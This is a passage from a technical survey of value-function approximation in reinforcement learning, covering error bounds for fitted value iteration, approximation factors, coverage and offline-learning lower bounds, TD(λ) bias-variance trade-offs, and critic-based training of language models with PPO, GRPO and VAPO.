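The bound also indicates how to divide a fixed number n of simulated transitions per action and round. For p = 2, N should grow as n^(2/3) and M as n^(1/3). The estimation error then shrinks as n^(−1/6), so halving it takes 64 times as much data. A comparable proof for ordinary regression gives n^(−1/4), or 16 times as much data. (These rates are for the error, not its square.) The difference comes from the upward bias of the maximum, which only a larger M reduces. Munos and Szepesvári expect that learning action values Q(s, a) would avoid this loss but require a larger function class.

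### The car-replacement experiment

Munos and Szepesvári tested the bound on a problem with a known solution. The state is a car's accumulated use, x, and at each step the owner keeps the car or replaces it. Upkeep costs 4x, and replacement costs 30. Each step adds a random amount of use, 2 on average. The discount factor γ is 0.6. The optimal policy is to replace the car once x exceeds about 4.87. V* falls from about −18.7 for a new car to −48.7 at that threshold and is constant beyond it.

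They ran 20 rounds of fitted value iteration with polynomials as the class, drawing states uniformly between 0 and 10. They varied the degree of the polynomials up to 50 and averaged the largest error |V*(x) − V_K(x)| over 100 runs, for three sample settings:

- N = 100 states and M = 10 next states per action
- N = 100 and M = 100
- N = 1,000 and M = 10

The error fell at first as the polynomial degree rose, because low-degree polynomials could not fit the Bellman updates well. It then rose again as the polynomials began to fit the noise in the targets, though larger samples reduced this overfitting. The kink in V* at the replacement threshold is hard for any polynomial to fit, and the resulting error shrank only slowly as the degree increased.

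So in this problem, class size and sample size trade off much as they do in ordinary regression. The setting is favourable, however, because the state has one dimension, the random use smooths the updates, and the low discount factor keeps the multiplier small. C is at most 5, so for p = 2 the bound multiplies ε_B by at most about 17. The experiment also measured errors in the values rather than the loss from acting on them, because the policy became nearly optimal too quickly for its loss to be informative.

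Munos and Szepesvári also compared drawing fresh samples each round with reusing one set throughout. Reuse makes the errors of successive rounds correlated, which could amplify them. Their test used polynomials of degree 5, ten rounds and 100 states, with either 10 fresh next states per round or the same 100 next states in every round, so the total amount of simulation was equal. Reuse gave a clearly lower variance and little extra bias. Their bounds favour reuse more strongly as γ approaches 1, because fresh sampling must then divide the simulation budget among more rounds.

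### Approximation factors

The inherent Bellman error describes a class together with an environment. Another way to measure the cost of bootstrapping is to compare the learned function with the best one in the class. The approximation factor of a method is the ratio

‖v̂ − V‖ / inf over f in F of ‖f − V‖

where v̂ is the function that the method returns given unlimited data. Least-squares regression on observed returns has a factor of 1, since it converges to the best function in the class. Bootstrapping can converge to a worse one.

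For TD learning with a linear class and a fixed policy, a short proof limits how much worse. Let μ be the long-run distribution of states under the policy, let ‖·‖ be the root-mean-square size of a function under μ, and let Π be the projection of a function onto its best approximation in F. Write (Pf)(s) for the expected value of f at the next state. Three facts are needed:

- ‖Pf‖ ≤ ‖f‖. The square of an average is at most the average of the squares, and one step of the policy leaves μ unchanged.
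- ‖Πf‖ ≤ ‖f‖, because a perpendicular projection never lengthens a vector.
- TD learning converges to the function v̂ that satisfies v̂ = ΠTv̂.

For a fixed policy, Tf − Tg = γP(f − g). The first two facts then imply that applying T and projecting shrinks the distance between any two functions by at least a factor of γ. Since V = TV,

‖v̂ − ΠV‖ = ‖ΠTv̂ − ΠTV‖ ≤ γ‖v̂ − V‖

The difference v̂ − ΠV lies inside the class, and ΠV − V is perpendicular to it. By Pythagoras' theorem,

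‖v̂ − V‖² = ‖v̂ − ΠV‖² + ‖ΠV − V‖² ≤ γ²‖v̂ − V‖² + ‖ΠV − V‖²

Rearranging gives

‖v̂ − V‖ ≤ ‖ΠV − V‖ / √(1 − γ²)

The approximation factor is therefore at most 1/√(1 − γ²), which is 2.3 at γ = 0.9 and 7.1 at γ = 0.99. For squared error, the factor at γ = 0.99 is about 50.

An environment with two states can reach this limit. Suppose the agent alternates between them, with rewards of 2.8 in state 1 and −2.6 in state 2, and γ is 0.8. The true values are then 2 and −1. If the estimates must have the form (w, 2w), the best weight is 0, which regression on returns would find, and the mean squared error is 2.5. The bootstrapped fit settles at w = −4/3, where the estimates are −1.33 and −2.67 and the mean squared error is 6.94. Its root-mean-square error is 1/√(1 − 0.8²), or about 1.67, times that of the best fit.

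Most problems are less extreme than the worst case. *Optimal oracle inequalities for solving projected fixed-point equations* (2020) replaces the worst-case factor with one that depends on the environment and the features, which never exceeds the worst-case factor and can be much smaller. A higher approximation factor may also be worth accepting in exchange for less noisy targets. Targets that add up several observed rewards before bootstrapping are a compromise, with an intermediate approximation factor and intermediate noise.

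### When the data come from another distribution

The proof relies on μ being the policy's long-run distribution. For other distributions, ‖Pf‖ can exceed ‖f‖, because one step may lead to states with little weight under μ. *On Generalized Bellman Equations and Temporal-Difference Learning* (2017) notes that a Bellman update followed by projection then usually no longer shrinks distances, unless the norm is chosen to ensure that it does.

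Amortila, Jiang and Szepesvári (2023), in *The Optimal Approximation Factors in Misspecified Off-Policy Value Function Estimation*, asked what the best possible factor is in this case. They gave the learner unlimited data from an arbitrary state distribution μ, a fixed policy and a linear class. Their main algorithm is least-squares temporal difference learning (LSTD), which solves directly for the weights at which the bootstrapped fit reproduces itself. To do so it inverts the matrix

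A = E[φ(s)(φ(s) − γφ(s′))ᵀ]

where φ(s) is the vector of features.

In the original two-state counterexample, with equal amounts of data from both states, A is the single number (5 − 6γ)/2. At γ = 0.9, A is −0.2 and LSTD returns the correct weight of 0, even though fitted value iteration diverges. At γ = 5/6, A is zero, so every weight satisfies the equation and LSTD has no unique solution. When A is close to zero, a small misfit becomes a large error. For example, if γ = 0.9 and the rewards are 2.9 in state 1 and −0.1 in state 2, the true values are 2 and −1 and the best weight is still 0. LSTD returns −6.75, and its root-mean-square error is 6.8 times that of the best weight.

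The optimal factors depend on which states the data cover and whether the learner can distinguish them. Under aliasing, the learner observes only a state's features, so it cannot distinguish two states with the same features.

| Data | Factor for average error under μ | Factor for largest error over all states |
|---|---|---|
| Some states may be missing, with or without aliasing | about √(1 + (γκ/σ)²) | about 1 + (1 + γ)/σ_A |
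| Every state appears, with aliasing | about √(1 + (γκ/σ)²) | 2/(1 − γ) |
| Every state appears, no aliasing | 1 | 1 |

Here κ is the largest factor by which taking one step of the policy and then projecting can enlarge a function, and σ_A is the smallest singular value of A, which is close to zero when A is nearly non-invertible. The quantity σ is the same as σ_A, but computed after rescaling the features. "About" means up to a constant multiple when the factors are large. For the two-state problem with the changed rewards, the formula in the top row gives an upper bound of 15 on the factor, which is actually 6.8.

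When states may be missing, LSTD achieves the factors in the top row, and Amortila and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better across all problems with the same constants. They prove this with sets of environments that produce identical data but have different value functions, so a learner that guesses well for one must be wrong for another. The factor can be infinite when the class contains a function that is correct on all the sampled states but the data cannot identify it.

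If every state appears in the data and the learner can tell the states apart, it can learn all the rewards and transition probabilities from unlimited data. It can then compute V exactly and pick the closest function in the class, which gives a factor of 1. With limited data, however, estimation error also matters, because learning the transitions of every state separately takes far more data than fitting a few weights.

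With aliasing, the learner can build a similar model that treats each distinct feature vector as one state. This guarantees a factor of 2/(1 − γ) for the largest error, or 200 at γ = 0.99, and no method can guarantee a smaller one. For the average error, the factor can be unbounded under aliasing even with complete coverage, because a state that is rare in the data adds little to the best-in-class error, but the values of many common states may depend on it.

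### Low Bellman error does not imply low value error

In practice nobody knows V, so it is tempting to check a learned function against the Bellman equation instead. For an estimate Q of a fixed policy's action values, the Bellman error at (s, a) is

b(s, a) = Q(s, a) − E[r + γQ(s′, a′)]

The Bellman error b is defined for a single function Q, while the inherent Bellman error is defined for a class of functions. If b is zero at every state and action, Q is correct. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) shows that a small but nonzero b is much weaker evidence that Q is accurate, and that even b = 0 on all of the data proves little.

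Let e(s, a) be the value error, the difference between Q and the true action value. Substituting into the definition gives

b(s, a) = e(s, a) − γE[e(s′, a′)]

Errors with the same sign at successive states partly cancel in the Bellman error. If Q is too high by 1 everywhere, the Bellman error at γ = 0.99 is 0.01. If Q is instead too high or too low by 1 independently at random, the average absolute Bellman error is about 1, although the value error is the same size. A function that is too high by 100 everywhere also has a Bellman error of 1. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that if the average absolute Bellman error over the states and actions the policy visits is 1, the average value error at this γ can be anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

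Missing data make the problem worse. Suppose that all rewards are zero and the data contain a single transition, from state 0 to state 1. Setting the value of state 0 to 50 and that of state 1 to 50/γ makes the Bellman error on the data exactly zero, but the correct values are both zero. Any number could replace 50, because the data contain no transition out of state 1 to constrain its value.

Fujimoto and colleagues then compared two ways of training neural networks on five simulated robot tasks. Bellman residual minimisation adjusts both Q(s, a) and Q(s′, a′) to reduce the squared Bellman error. Fitted Q-evaluation is the counterpart of fitted value iteration for a fixed policy. It holds Q(s′, a′) constant while it fits Q(s, a), then updates the target. The data came either from the policy being evaluated or from noisy versions of it. The table gives results for two of the tasks, with value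 error as a fraction of the average true value.

| Task and data | Residual minimisation: squared Bellman error | Residual minimisation: value error | Fitted Q-evaluation: squared Bellman error | Fitted Q-evaluation: value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, same policy | 0.96 | 0.03 | 38.96 | 0.03 |
| HalfCheetah, noise 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 144.04 | 0.25 |
| Humanoid, same policy | 1.11 | 0.06 | 45.58 | 0.02 |
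| Humanoid, noise 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 483.69 | 0.10 |

On the noisiest data, residual minimisation had a far lower Bellman error than fitted Q-evaluation but two to six times the value error. Compared with its results on data from the policy being evaluated, its Bellman error was lower, but its value error was at least ten times as high. Random transitions cannot explain this, because these simulators are deterministic. In a random environment, a squared error computed from one sampled next state also includes the variance of the target, which biases residual minimisation.

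A more likely explanation is that residual minimisation can reduce its loss by changing Q(s′, a′) at states and actions that the data do not cover. Fitted Q-evaluation cannot do this because it holds the target fixed during each fit, but it still depends on the network's estimates for those states and actions. Fujimoto and colleagues show that an exact update on the data reduces the largest value error on the data if that error is currently greater than γ times the largest expected error at the next step. The network therefore has to generalise well during training as well as afterwards.

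The Bellman error is more useful when the data come from the policy under evaluation. Fujimoto and colleagues found that average Bellman error correlated strongly with value error among functions trained on such data by the same algorithm. The correlation did not hold between algorithms. Even with a million transitions from the policy itself, residual minimisation had the lowest Bellman error of the three methods and usually the highest value error, while regression on observed returns had the highest Bellman error.

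## When more data does not help

Regression bounds limit the average error over the training distribution μ. An agent that acts on its value estimates may visit a different mix of states, where its average error can be much larger. More data from μ lowers the estimation error only slowly in states that are rare under μ. In states that never occur under μ, the estimates depend entirely on how the function class extrapolates from other states.

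### The concentrability coefficient

Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, measure this mismatch with a simple form of the concentrability coefficient C. Let ν be any distribution over states and actions that some policy produces after some number of steps. C is the smallest number for which

ν(s, a) ≤ C μ(s, a)

at every state and action and for every such ν. It follows that for any function g, such as the error of a value estimate,

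E_ν[g²] ≤ C E_μ[g²]

The mean squared error over the states that a policy visits is therefore at most C times the mean squared error over the data, and the root-mean-square error is at most √C times as large.

Suppose a robot records 10,000 returns, 9,900 in a corridor and 100 in a stairwell. Some policy takes the robot straight to the stairwell, so C is 1/0.01 = 100. Let the noise variance be 25. If the class has a separate number for each place, the estimation error is 25/9,900 in the corridor and 25/100 in the stairwell. If the class has one number for both places, and the true values are 10 in the corridor and 0 in the stairwell, the best number for these data is 9.9.

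| Squared error | Average over the data | In the stairwell | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimation error, one number per place | 0.005 | 0.25 | 50 |
| Approximation error, one number for both | 0.99 | 98.01 | 99 |

More data of the same kind would shrink the 0.25, although 99 of every 100 new returns would come from the corridor. The 98.01 would not change.

C plays the same part when the targets are bootstrapped. Chen and Jiang analyse fitted Q-iteration, the version of fitted value iteration that learns action values from a fixed data set. After many rounds, the loss of the greedy policy is at most of order

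[ V_max √(C log(|F|/δ)/n) + √C ε_B ] / (1 − γ)²

plus a cross term that never dominates. Here ε_B is the inherent Bellman error. If C rises from 1 to 100, a hundred times as much data restores the estimation term, but the approximation term stays ten times as large.

This definition of C is demanding because it covers every policy, including bad ones. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020) gives an example with one state and two actions, where the data mostly contain the good action. If the good action makes up 99.9% of the data, C is 1,000, because some policy always picks the bad action. Single-policy coverage is a weaker requirement that bounds the ratio for only one policy, usually the best. The best policy's ratio in this example is about 1.001.

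C also depends on the environment, and sometimes no data set can make it small. Chen and Jiang use a tree in which two actions at each of 20 steps lead to 2²⁰ leaves, about a million. Under any data distribution, some leaf has a probability of at most 2⁻²⁰, but some policy always reaches that leaf, so C is at least a million. Every leaf gives a reward of 1 with probability ½, except one leaf where the probability is slightly higher. If the class has one value function for each possible position of that leaf, the natural log of its size is only about 14, but finding the leaf still takes at least on the order of a million samples.

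Other large environments are much easier to cover. Chen and Jiang prove that if an agent sees camera images that depend on a small number of hidden states, some mixture of policies produces data with C no larger than the number of hidden states times the number of actions. For a maze with 100 cells and four actions, C is at most 400, however many images the camera can produce.

### Covering the features is not enough

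In offline learning, the agent has a fixed data set and cannot collect more. *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (Wang, Foster and Kakade, 2020) shows that in this setting, even with a linear class, it is not enough for the data to cover the features instead of the states. It would be enough in ordinary regression. If V is linear in d features and the data vary in every feature direction, least squares recovers all d weights, so the estimates are accurate even in states that the data never contained.

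In one setting, each run lasts H steps, the action values of every policy are exactly linear in d features, and the data are spread over the feature directions as evenly as possible, yet any algorithm still needs on the order of (d/2)^H samples to estimate a policy's value to within a constant error.

In the construction with d = 8 and H = 10, each level has four ordinary states and a hub state. From an ordinary state, one action leads to the next level's hub and the other to an ordinary state. The hub's feature vector is half the sum of the feature vectors of the four actions that lead to the next hub. Those four actions have equal values, so by linearity the hub's value is twice that of each action. Each action has the same value as the hub it leads to, so values double at every level.

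The data never contain a hub, and all rewards are zero except at the last level, where ordinary states give a reward of +1 or −1 with a mean of r₀. The hub at the first level has a value of 1,024 r₀, so its value is 0 if r₀ is 0 and 1 if r₀ is 1/1,024. Telling these two cases apart takes about a million (1,024²) samples, although the environment has only 50 states. Working backwards from the last level with least squares gives an unbiased estimate, but the error doubles at each level.

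C is infinite in this example because policies reach hubs that are missing from the data. Wang and colleagues show that least squares would work if the mismatch were milder. Let C_h be the largest factor by which the mean square of a linear function can grow from the data at level h to the states and actions that follow the data at level h − 1. Their bound on the squared error contains the product of these factors, which can be large even when each factor is small. If C_h is 1.1 at each of 50 levels, the product is 117. Completeness also removes the exponential dependence on the number of levels.

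### Features that are almost right

So far the features were exact and the data were fixed. Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, instead let the agent choose its own actions and even tell it where every action leads, so that only the rewards are unknown. The features are slightly wrong: for every policy, the best linear function misses the true action values by at most δ. The number of runs needed to find a good policy can then be at least of order

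min( |S|, 2^H, exp(dδ²/16) )

where |S| is the number of states.

The environment is again a binary tree, but one leaf gives a reward of 1 and the rest give 0. Each state gets a random feature vector of length about 1. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so their inner products are close to zero. If the weights at each level are the feature vector of the one state that leads to the reward, the prediction is about 1 at that state and within δ of 0 at all the others, so the class contains a good approximation. But the agent has to know where the reward is to find these weights.

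If the features were exact, each visited leaf would give one exact equation for the d weights, and d independent equations would determine them. With an allowed error of δ, a reward of 0 at one leaf rules out almost nothing beyond that leaf, so the agent has to search leaf by leaf.

The bound rises sharply once δ exceeds a threshold of order √(H/d). With H = 20 and d = 10,000, for example, it is about five runs at δ = 0.05 and about a million at δ = 0.15. Extra features usually reduce δ, but they also lower the threshold, so four times as many features help only if they at least halve δ. Du and colleagues report that Lattimore and Szepesvári later proved a matching positive result for learners that can start a simulation from any state.

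For any fixed distribution of states, regression needs only a modest sample to fit the features well. The obstacle is that the agent does not know which distribution to fit, because that depends on where the reward is.

### Exact values and full coverage

Chen and Jiang conjectured that a learner can fail even when the class contains the true value function and C is small. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) proved this in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*. In their example, C is at most 16, there are two actions, and the class contains two functions, one of which is exactly right for every policy. The number of samples any algorithm needs still grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states.

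At the start, action 1 leads to a known payoff of 3/8, leaving discounting aside. Action 2 leads to a random member of a hidden subset of a large pool of intermediate states. From this subset the agent moves on to X, which pays 1, or to Y, which pays 0. No policy can reach the rest of the pool, but the data include it. Those unreachable states lead to Y or to Z, and the data never contain Z. The learner has to decide which of two cases it is in:

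| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the pool in the hidden subset | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance of X from the hidden subset | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance of Z from the rest | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Payoff at Z | 1/3 | 1 |
| Value of every intermediate state | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Overall frequency of X, Y and Z in the data | 1/8, 1/2, 3/8 | 1/8, 1/2, 3/8 |
| Better first action | 1 | 2 |

The overall frequencies are identical, so single visits to intermediate states carry almost no information. The learner has to see the same state several times, which is rare when the pool of states is large. Even the cube root of the number of states can be large. An image of 100 black-or-white pixels has about 10³⁰ possible states, and the cube root of that is 10¹⁰.

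Foster and colleagues call the cause over-coverage, meaning that the data include states the agent cannot reach. If the data contained only reachable states, a small sample would show whether X follows a quarter or half of the time, but the unreachable states hide this difference. A second theorem covers data collected by running policies. In that setting, the number of samples needed grows polynomially with the number of states, or exponentially with C or 1/(1 − γ).

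Completeness would require the class in this example to contain the Bellman update of the wrong function, which in case 1 assigns 1/4 to the hidden subset and 3/4 to the other intermediate states. To represent this update for every possible subset, the class would need a separate function for each one, and its log-size would grow in proportion to the number of states.

### Conditions that restore learning

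Under completeness, Chen and Jiang prove that fitted Q-iteration comes within εV_max of the best policy with

n = O( C log(|F|/δ) / (ε²(1 − γ)⁴) )

samples. They obtain the same rate without a separate completeness assumption when the learner searches a class of environment models that contains the true one. Each candidate model determines its own value function and updates, so the learner can construct a complete class from the models. In the hidden-subset example this does not help, because there is one model for each subset.

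Xie and Jiang (2020), in *Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability*, drop the completeness assumption and strengthen the coverage assumption. They require that, for every state and action, reachable or not, the probability of moving to any next state is at most a fixed multiple of that next state's probability in the data. In the hidden-subset example, the data would then have to include Z, whose payoff shows which case holds.

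Their algorithm compares candidate functions in pairs. To test f against f′, it rounds both functions and groups the state-action pairs that have the same rounded value under f and the same rounded value under f′. It then applies a bootstrapped update to f, averages the result within each group, and measures how much this changes f. The true function Q* hardly changes, whichever function it is tested against. When a bad f is tested against Q*, a function that is constant on each group can represent Q*, and Q* is the only function that the averaged update leaves unchanged, so f must change. The algorithm returns the function whose largest change across all its tests is smallest.

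But the method needs a sample size that grows as C²/(ε⁴(1 − γ)⁸), so halving ε takes 16 times as much data instead of four. The number of comparisons also grows as the square of the number of candidates, which limits the method to short lists. If the class misses Q* by at most ε_F at every state and action, the bound gains a term of (4 + 8√C)ε_F/(1 − γ)², so poor coverage amplifies the effect of misspecification. Amortila and colleagues showed that some amplification of this kind is unavoidable even with unlimited data.

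A learner can also do without completeness if each record contains more information. *Risk Bounds and Rademacher Complexity in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Duan, Jin and Li, 2021) considers data with two independent next states for each state and action, which a simulator can supply. Half the squared difference between the two next-state values estimates the variance of the target, so the learner can subtract it from the squared error and minimise the Bellman error directly. In the hidden-subset example, both draws lead to X with probability 1/32 in case 1 and 1/16 in case 2, so a few hundred pairs would usually be enough to distinguish the cases.

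Recordings of whole runs are another substitute. *A Tutorial* (Che, 2025), a survey focused on linear classes, lists a 2024 result by Tkachuk and colleagues. If the class can represent the values of every policy and the data cover every policy, learning is possible from whole runs but not from separate transitions.

Completeness can also hold partially. *When is Realizability Sufficient for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* defines an incompleteness factor β, the largest fraction of a function's Bellman error that the class cannot represent:

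β = sup over f in F of [ inf over g in F of ‖g − Tf‖ / ‖f − Tf‖ ]

It is 0 for a complete class and never exceeds 1. If the class contains the true value function of a fixed policy, the prediction error is at most of order

1/(1 − γ) · 1/(1 − β) · √(C log(|F|/δ)/n)

When β is below 1, incompleteness slows learning but leaves no permanent error. With a β of 0.7, learning takes about 11 times as much data as with a complete class. In the two-state example where fitted value iteration diverges, β is 0.976, so the error bound is 42 times as large, and offsetting that increase takes about 1,800 times as much data. In the hidden-subset example, β is 1 and the bound gives no guarantee.

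### When the data cover only the best policy

Covering every policy is often unrealistic, so many offline algorithms aim to need only data that cover the best policy. These algorithms are pessimistic, meaning that they avoid actions whose values the data do not support. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026) prove in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* that covering the best policy is not enough, even if the class is complete and contains the optimal action values.

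In the example, the agent first chooses between two actions, u and v. One gives a reward of 1 with probability ½ and the other with probability ½ + Δ. The better action leads through a large group of states to a place where action z gives a reward of 1. The other leads through a second large group to a place where x or y gives a reward of 1, but the data there contain only z. The agent can reliably collect the reward only where z gives it, but both places have the same optimal value, so knowing the values does not show which place is safe.

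To find out which action leads there, the learner can compare the first rewards, which takes about 1/Δ² samples, or wait until the same intermediate state appears both after a first action and before a final place, which takes about √|S| samples. For Δ = 0.01 and 100 million states, each method takes on the order of 10,000 samples.

Liu and colleagues bound the loss by a sum of two parts. Estimation error measures how inconsistent the remaining candidate functions are with the true environment. Decision complexity measures how much the agent may lose by having to choose one policy for all the environments those candidates allow. A large gap between the best and second-best actions keeps decision complexity small, as does a suitable penalty for departing from a reference policy. Either condition, combined with completeness, makes learning possible. The analysis covers Conservative Q-Learning,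 a widely used pessimistic algorithm that previously had such guarantees only when values were stored in a table.

| What the class can represent | What the data cover | Is this enough? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every policy's values, linearly | All feature directions | No | Wang and colleagues |
| Every policy's values, nearly linearly | Whatever the agent chooses to visit | Not if the error is above about √(H/d) | Du and colleagues |
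| Every policy's values | Every policy, as separate transitions | No | Foster and colleagues |
| Optimal values | Every possible next state | Yes | Xie and Jiang |
| Optimal values and all Bellman updates | Every policy | Yes | Chen and Jiang |
| Optimal values and all Bellman updates | The best policy only | No | Liu and colleagues |

### What the lower bounds mean for ordinary problems

Each lower bound means that, for any algorithm, some problem in a specified family is hard, but it does not establish how common such problems are. If an algorithm succeeds with a realizable class and good coverage, the negative results imply only that some other property of the problem helped.

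Ordinary problems often have such properties. The hidden-subset example needs random transitions. When transitions are deterministic, a second draw would repeat the first, and realizability with a small C is sufficient. The hidden subset is also scattered at random through the pool. In most physical environments, similar states behave similarly, so a learner can combine their transitions instead of waiting for exact repeats. In the tree of Du and colleagues, the agent gets no reward until it finds one particular leaf, but many tasks give partial rewards along the way or come with expert demonstrations.

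Du and colleagues point out that almost any choice of random features makes their tree hard, so the difficulty does not depend on a peculiar representation. Their bound also applies to neural networks in the worst case, because a class that contains all the linear functions is at least as hard to learn. The bound does not rule out a particular network finding better features during training.

The positive bounds are also a poor guide to typical errors. With γ = 0.9, C = 100 and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound for the tournament multiplies ε_F by 8,400, although no policy's value can be more than 10 below optimal.

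The exponential sample requirement found by Wang and colleagues applies to a fixed data set. If the agent can run its current policy and record the returns, it visits the hubs and observes their values directly, so it needs only polynomially many samples.

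## Shifting the balance through return length, discounting, regularisation and model selection

With the network and the data fixed, a programmer can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. Training targets that include more observed rewards depend less on the learner's flawed estimates, but they are noisier. A lower discount factor, a coarser description of the state or a penalty on large weights makes the learned value function less sensitive to noise, but introduces a systematic error that more data does not remove. The best setting depends on how much data there is, so the programmer also needs a way to compare the resulting value functions.

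### Return length

A training target can include any number of observed rewards before it falls back on the current estimate f. The k-step target is

r_t + γ r_{t+1} + … + γ^{k−1} r_{t+k−1} + γ^k f(s_{t+k})

The k-step target is the bootstrapped target when k = 1 and the observed return when k reaches the end of the run. Errors in the value estimate f are weighted by γ^k, so they matter less as k grows, but the target then depends on more chance events.

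Singh and Dayan (1998), in *Analytical Mean Squared Error Curves for Temporal Difference Learning*, derived exact formulas for the bias and variance of such estimates in lookup tables, which store a separate number for each state. Kearns and Singh (2000), in *"Bias-Variance" Error Bounds for Temporal Difference Updates*, then proved a bound that holds in any environment with rewards between −1 and 1. Their learner also uses a table and works in phases. In each phase it collects n new runs from every state and replaces each estimate with the average of its n k-step targets. If Δ_t is the largest error after phase t, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

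Δ_t ≤ (1 − γ^k)/(1 − γ) · √(3 log(k/δ)/n) + γ^k Δ_{t−1}

The square root bounds the difference between the average of n rewards and its expectation at each of the k steps, and the fraction in front of it adds up the k discounted deviations. The last term is the error carried over from the previous phase.

Applying the bound repeatedly from a starting error of 1 gives the values below, for γ = 0.9, n = 3,000 and δ = 0.1.

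| Phases | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| 40 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.74 |

Long targets are better at first because the initial estimates are poor, but short targets are better once the estimates are good. Kearns and Singh therefore proposed starting with long targets (large k) and reducing k over time. They tested this on a ring of five states, where the agent moves one state clockwise with probability 0.95 and otherwise stays put. Two neighbouring states give rewards of +1 and −1, and the others give 0. With γ = 0.98 and 40 runs per state and phase, larger values of k converged faster but to a higher final error, and a decreasing schedule beat every fixed k they tried.

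A table can represent every value function, so the inherited error fades with more phases. If the class is too small, part of it remains. The standard result on this concerns TD(λ), which averages the targets of all lengths and gives the k-step target a weight of (1 − λ)λ^{k−1}. Setting λ = 0 leaves only the one-step target, and λ = 1 gives the full return. For a linear class and states sampled as often as the policy visits them, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved in 1997 that TD(λ) converges to a function v̂ with

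‖v̂ − V‖ ≤ (1 − λγ)/(1 − γ) · ‖ΠV − V‖

where ΠV is the best function in the class. To see where the factor comes from, note that a k-step update shrinks the distance between two estimates by at least γ^k. The weighted average of these updates shrinks it by at least

b = (1 − λ)γ/(1 − λγ)

The earlier argument for λ = 0 then works with b in place of γ and gives a factor of 1/√(1 − b²). The bound above uses the triangle inequality instead of Pythagoras' theorem, so its factor is the larger 1/(1 − b), which equals (1 − λγ)/(1 − γ).

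The table shows both factors at γ = 0.99. The last column is the variance of the target if every reward has independent noise of variance 1 and f stays fixed. The reward l steps ahead has weight (γλ)^l, so this variance is 1/(1 − γ²λ²).

| λ | (1 − λγ)/(1 − γ) | 1/√(1 − b²) | Variance of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 7.1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 10.9 | 2.4 | 4.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 50.3 |

Raising λ from 0 to 0.9 removes most of the possible amplification and makes the targets about five times as noisy. Raising it from 0.9 to 1 makes them another ten times as noisy. The pattern is similar in the alternating two-state example with γ = 0.8. TD(λ) settles at a weight of −4(1 − λ)/3, so its mean squared error falls from 6.94 at λ = 0 to 3.61 at λ = 0.5 and 2.54 at λ = 0.9, close to the lowest possible value of 2.5.

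### Critics and sampled returns in language models

Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning face the same choice. The state is the prompt plus the tokens (word fragments) written so far, and the action is the next token. Often the only reward comes at the end, such as 1 for a correct answer to a maths problem and 0 for a wrong one. With these rewards and γ = 1, the value of a partial answer is the probability that the model will complete it correctly.

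Training raises or lowers the probability of each token according to its advantage, an estimate of how much better the outcome was than expected. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) estimates advantages with a critic, a learned value function V that trains alongside the policy. It uses generalized advantage estimation (GAE):

Â_t = Σ_l (γλ)^l [r_{t+l} + γV(s_{t+l+1}) − V(s_{t+l})]

This is the TD(λ) target minus V(s_t). At λ = 1 and γ = 1 it reduces to the final reward minus V(s_t). Errors in the critic then add noise to the policy's updates but no bias, because subtracting a number that depends only on the state does not change the expected update. When λ is below 1, errors in the critic can push the policy in the wrong direction.

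Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) has no critic. It samples several answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and usually divides by the group's standard deviation. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so GRPO cannot give good steps more credit than bad ones within an answer.

PPO has trouble with long answers at its customary λ of 0.95. The final reward has a weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006, in the target for a token 100 places earlier, so the critic learns almost entirely from its own estimates. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, found that PPO's answers became much shorter and its accuracy dropped soon after training began. Their modified method, VC-PPO, trains the critic on observed returns from a fixed policy before the main training, and uses λ = 1 for the critic's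 targets while keeping a lower λ for the policy.

On problems from the AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest, PPO scored 5.6%, GRPO 35.8% and VC-PPO 41.9% with answers limited to a context of about 8,000 tokens. Varying the policy's λ while the critic's stayed at 1 gave these scores:

| λ for the policy | AIME score (%) |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 34.3 |
| 0.95 | 41.3 |
| 0.99 | 41.9 |
| 1 | 29.4 |

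The policy did best with some bootstrapping, even though the critic needed unbiased targets. Yuan and colleagues suggest that noise in the targets harms regression less than it harms policy updates.

*VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) sets the policy's λ to 1 − 1/(0.05 l), where l is the length of the answer. The advantage then extends ahead over about a twentieth of the answer, which is 500 tokens in an answer of 10,000. With a fixed λ of 0.95, it extends about 20 tokens whatever the length. VAPO scored 60 on the 2024 AIME, against 50 for DAPO, which has no critic, and 5 for plain PPO. It scored 45 without the adaptive λ and 11 without pretraining the critic. The comparison with DAPO does not isolate the effect of the critic, because VAPO also trains the model to imitate its own correct answers, and removing that step alone lowered the score by six points.

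### How accurate the critics are

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari et al., 2024) measured critic error directly by having the model complete partial solutions to maths problems 256 times each and treating the success rate as the true value. A prediction counted as correct if it was within 0.05 of this rate. The accuracy of PPO's critic started low and rose to 65% during training. For most of training, the critic did little better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps. Yet it explained 70 to 90% of the variance in returns, which by the usual standard indicates a well-trained critic. A critic can achieve that by separating easy problems from hard ones, without recognising which steps help.

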